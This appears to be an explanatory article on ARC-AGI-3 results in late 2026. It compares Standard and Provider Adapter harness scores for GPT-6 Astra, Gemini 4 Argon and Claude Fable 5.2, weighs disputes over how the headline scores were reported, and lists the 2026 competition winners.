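In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it was releasing the model to a limited set of organisations that day and to API customers over the following days. Most outsiders therefore could not repeat the test immediately, although the memory features were already available to them.

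Disclosure was much better than in July, when OpenAI left out the cost. ARC Prize reported the harness, reasoning effort and cost of every run. Its announcement doesn't give finer settings, such as how long a conversation can get before compaction begins.

Some accounts made the adapter sound more like a custom harness than it was. The software developer Simon Willison called it OpenAI's "custom" harness, and Buntz (2026), in the trade magazine *R&D World*, called it both "custom" and "OpenAI-specific". The adapter is specific to OpenAI in that it calls OpenAI's features, and a Google model would need a different one, but that doesn't make it custom in Chollet's sense.

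ARC Prize's written definition of the adapter is looser than Chollet's in one way and stricter in another. It is looser because it describes "provider-designed context-management features" without requiring them to be general-purpose or open to every customer. Compaction that a provider tuned on grid games could fit that description, but Chollet's wording would exclude it.

The definition is stricter because it covers only context management. ARC Prize keeps other tools, including code execution, off by default and promises to declare any exception in the model's configuration. So neither harness normally includes the provider-run code interpreter that Chollet's wording would allow.

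### Did the harness produce the result?

TNW argued that OpenAI's headline score came from the harness. Its best evidence is the adapter run with no reasoning, which beat the Standard run at maximum reasoning by 34 points. Better memory evidently helped Astra more than any amount of extra reasoning. TNW concluded that the 99.9% score belonged to an assembled system rather than to the model OpenAI was selling.

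The gap between the harnesses is real, but the same kind of memory helped an earlier model much less. In OpenAI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the same features. The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra played the Semi-Private ones, but that difference is unlikely to account for 58 points. Without these features, Astra was still 55 points ahead of Sol. Astra needed the adapter to get close to 100%, but the adapter alone would not have been enough for Sol to get there.

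The contrast between a system and a model is also less sharp than TNW suggests. Customers who use Astra through OpenAI's API can use both features, so the adapter score is a fair guide to what they are buying, though a poor one for developers whose software sends the model only its earlier visible replies.

TNW's point about the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, is better supported. Those scores came from different harnesses, and TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had put them side by side without saying so. The comparable figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

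ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do, but it did not treat the near-perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It pointed out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call the model AGI.

### Parity among later models

By December 2026, Google and Anthropic also had models close to 100%. The Standard scores for the three later models in this table come from ARC Prize's 4 December results, as the news site Paktechstan reported them.

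| Model | Entered ARC Prize's results table | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

The adapter score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2 is inferred. ARC Prize lists the figure in its results table without naming a harness, but it is too high to be the Standard score.

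The choice of harness changes the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, while Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points with the Standard harness. The adapter scores are also so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the models well. They differ by 2.5 points, compared with 31.4 for the Standard scores. GPT-6.2 Astra barely improved on GPT-6 Astra with the adapter, but its Standard score rose by 7.6 points.

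Chollet had warned in July that different settings would create a parity problem, and these results show how hard it is to correct for. Gemini 4 Argon gained almost three times as many points from its adapter as Fable 5.2 did. Google's memory features may be better than Anthropic's, or Argon may be worse at taking notes. Fable 5.2 also had less room to improve, since it started above 80%. Separating these explanations would require running each model with the other company's features, but a full exchange is impossible because only a model's own provider can read its preserved reasoning.

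If the maker of an open-source model doesn't offer an API, ARC Prize tests the model through another company that runs it. If that company doesn't offer compaction or a way to preserve reasoning, ARC Prize can use only the Standard harness. The model's score would be valid, but nobody could fairly compare it with another model's adapter score.

ARC Prize publishes the two kinds of score separately and labels them. Someone deciding which product to use can look at the adapter score, and someone comparing models under the same rules can look at the Standard score. Adapter scores still aren't comparable across providers, because each one measures a model together with its company's software.

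The Standard scores measure a model's note-taking as well as its ability to solve the games, so a low score doesn't show that the model failed to understand a game.

### One figure without a harness

The labels help only when they are reported with the scores. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and did not name the harness in that passage. According to TNW, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. That matches the adapter run at max effort, while 99.9% comes from the run at high effort.

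ARC Prize's own results table has the same weakness. It gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without stating the harness, although ARC Prize promises in its policy to label every result. Readers can work out some of the missing labels. The highest Standard score is 81.2%, for Fable 5.2, so the higher figures for Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (96.37%) must come from a Provider Adapter.

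Lower scores are harder to classify. ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. The Opus 5 result dates from July, before the adapter existed, but the table alone doesn't show whether Sonnet 5.5 used an adapter or the Standard harness. If it used an adapter, much of the 42-point gap could be due to the harness. Otherwise, Sonnet 5.5 plays far better than Opus 5 under much the same rules.

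### Custom harnesses in the 2026 competition

Systems built to solve ARC-AGI-3 compete for prizes instead of being scored with either of the two harnesses. ARC Prize announced the winners on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, ahead of Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. All the winning systems are open source and can run offline, so they don't depend on a commercial API.

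The 72.56% shouldn't be ranked against Fable 5.2's 81.2%, because the competition uses the fully private games and limits entrants' computing power. But it is relevant to ARC Prize's earlier claim that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. Tufa Labs built its system for this benchmark but could not see the games that decided the contest, and the system still did well on them. ARC Prize also gave first place in the competition's paper track to Fox and colleagues for their searchable game log, the kind of added software ARC Prize excludes from both official scores.
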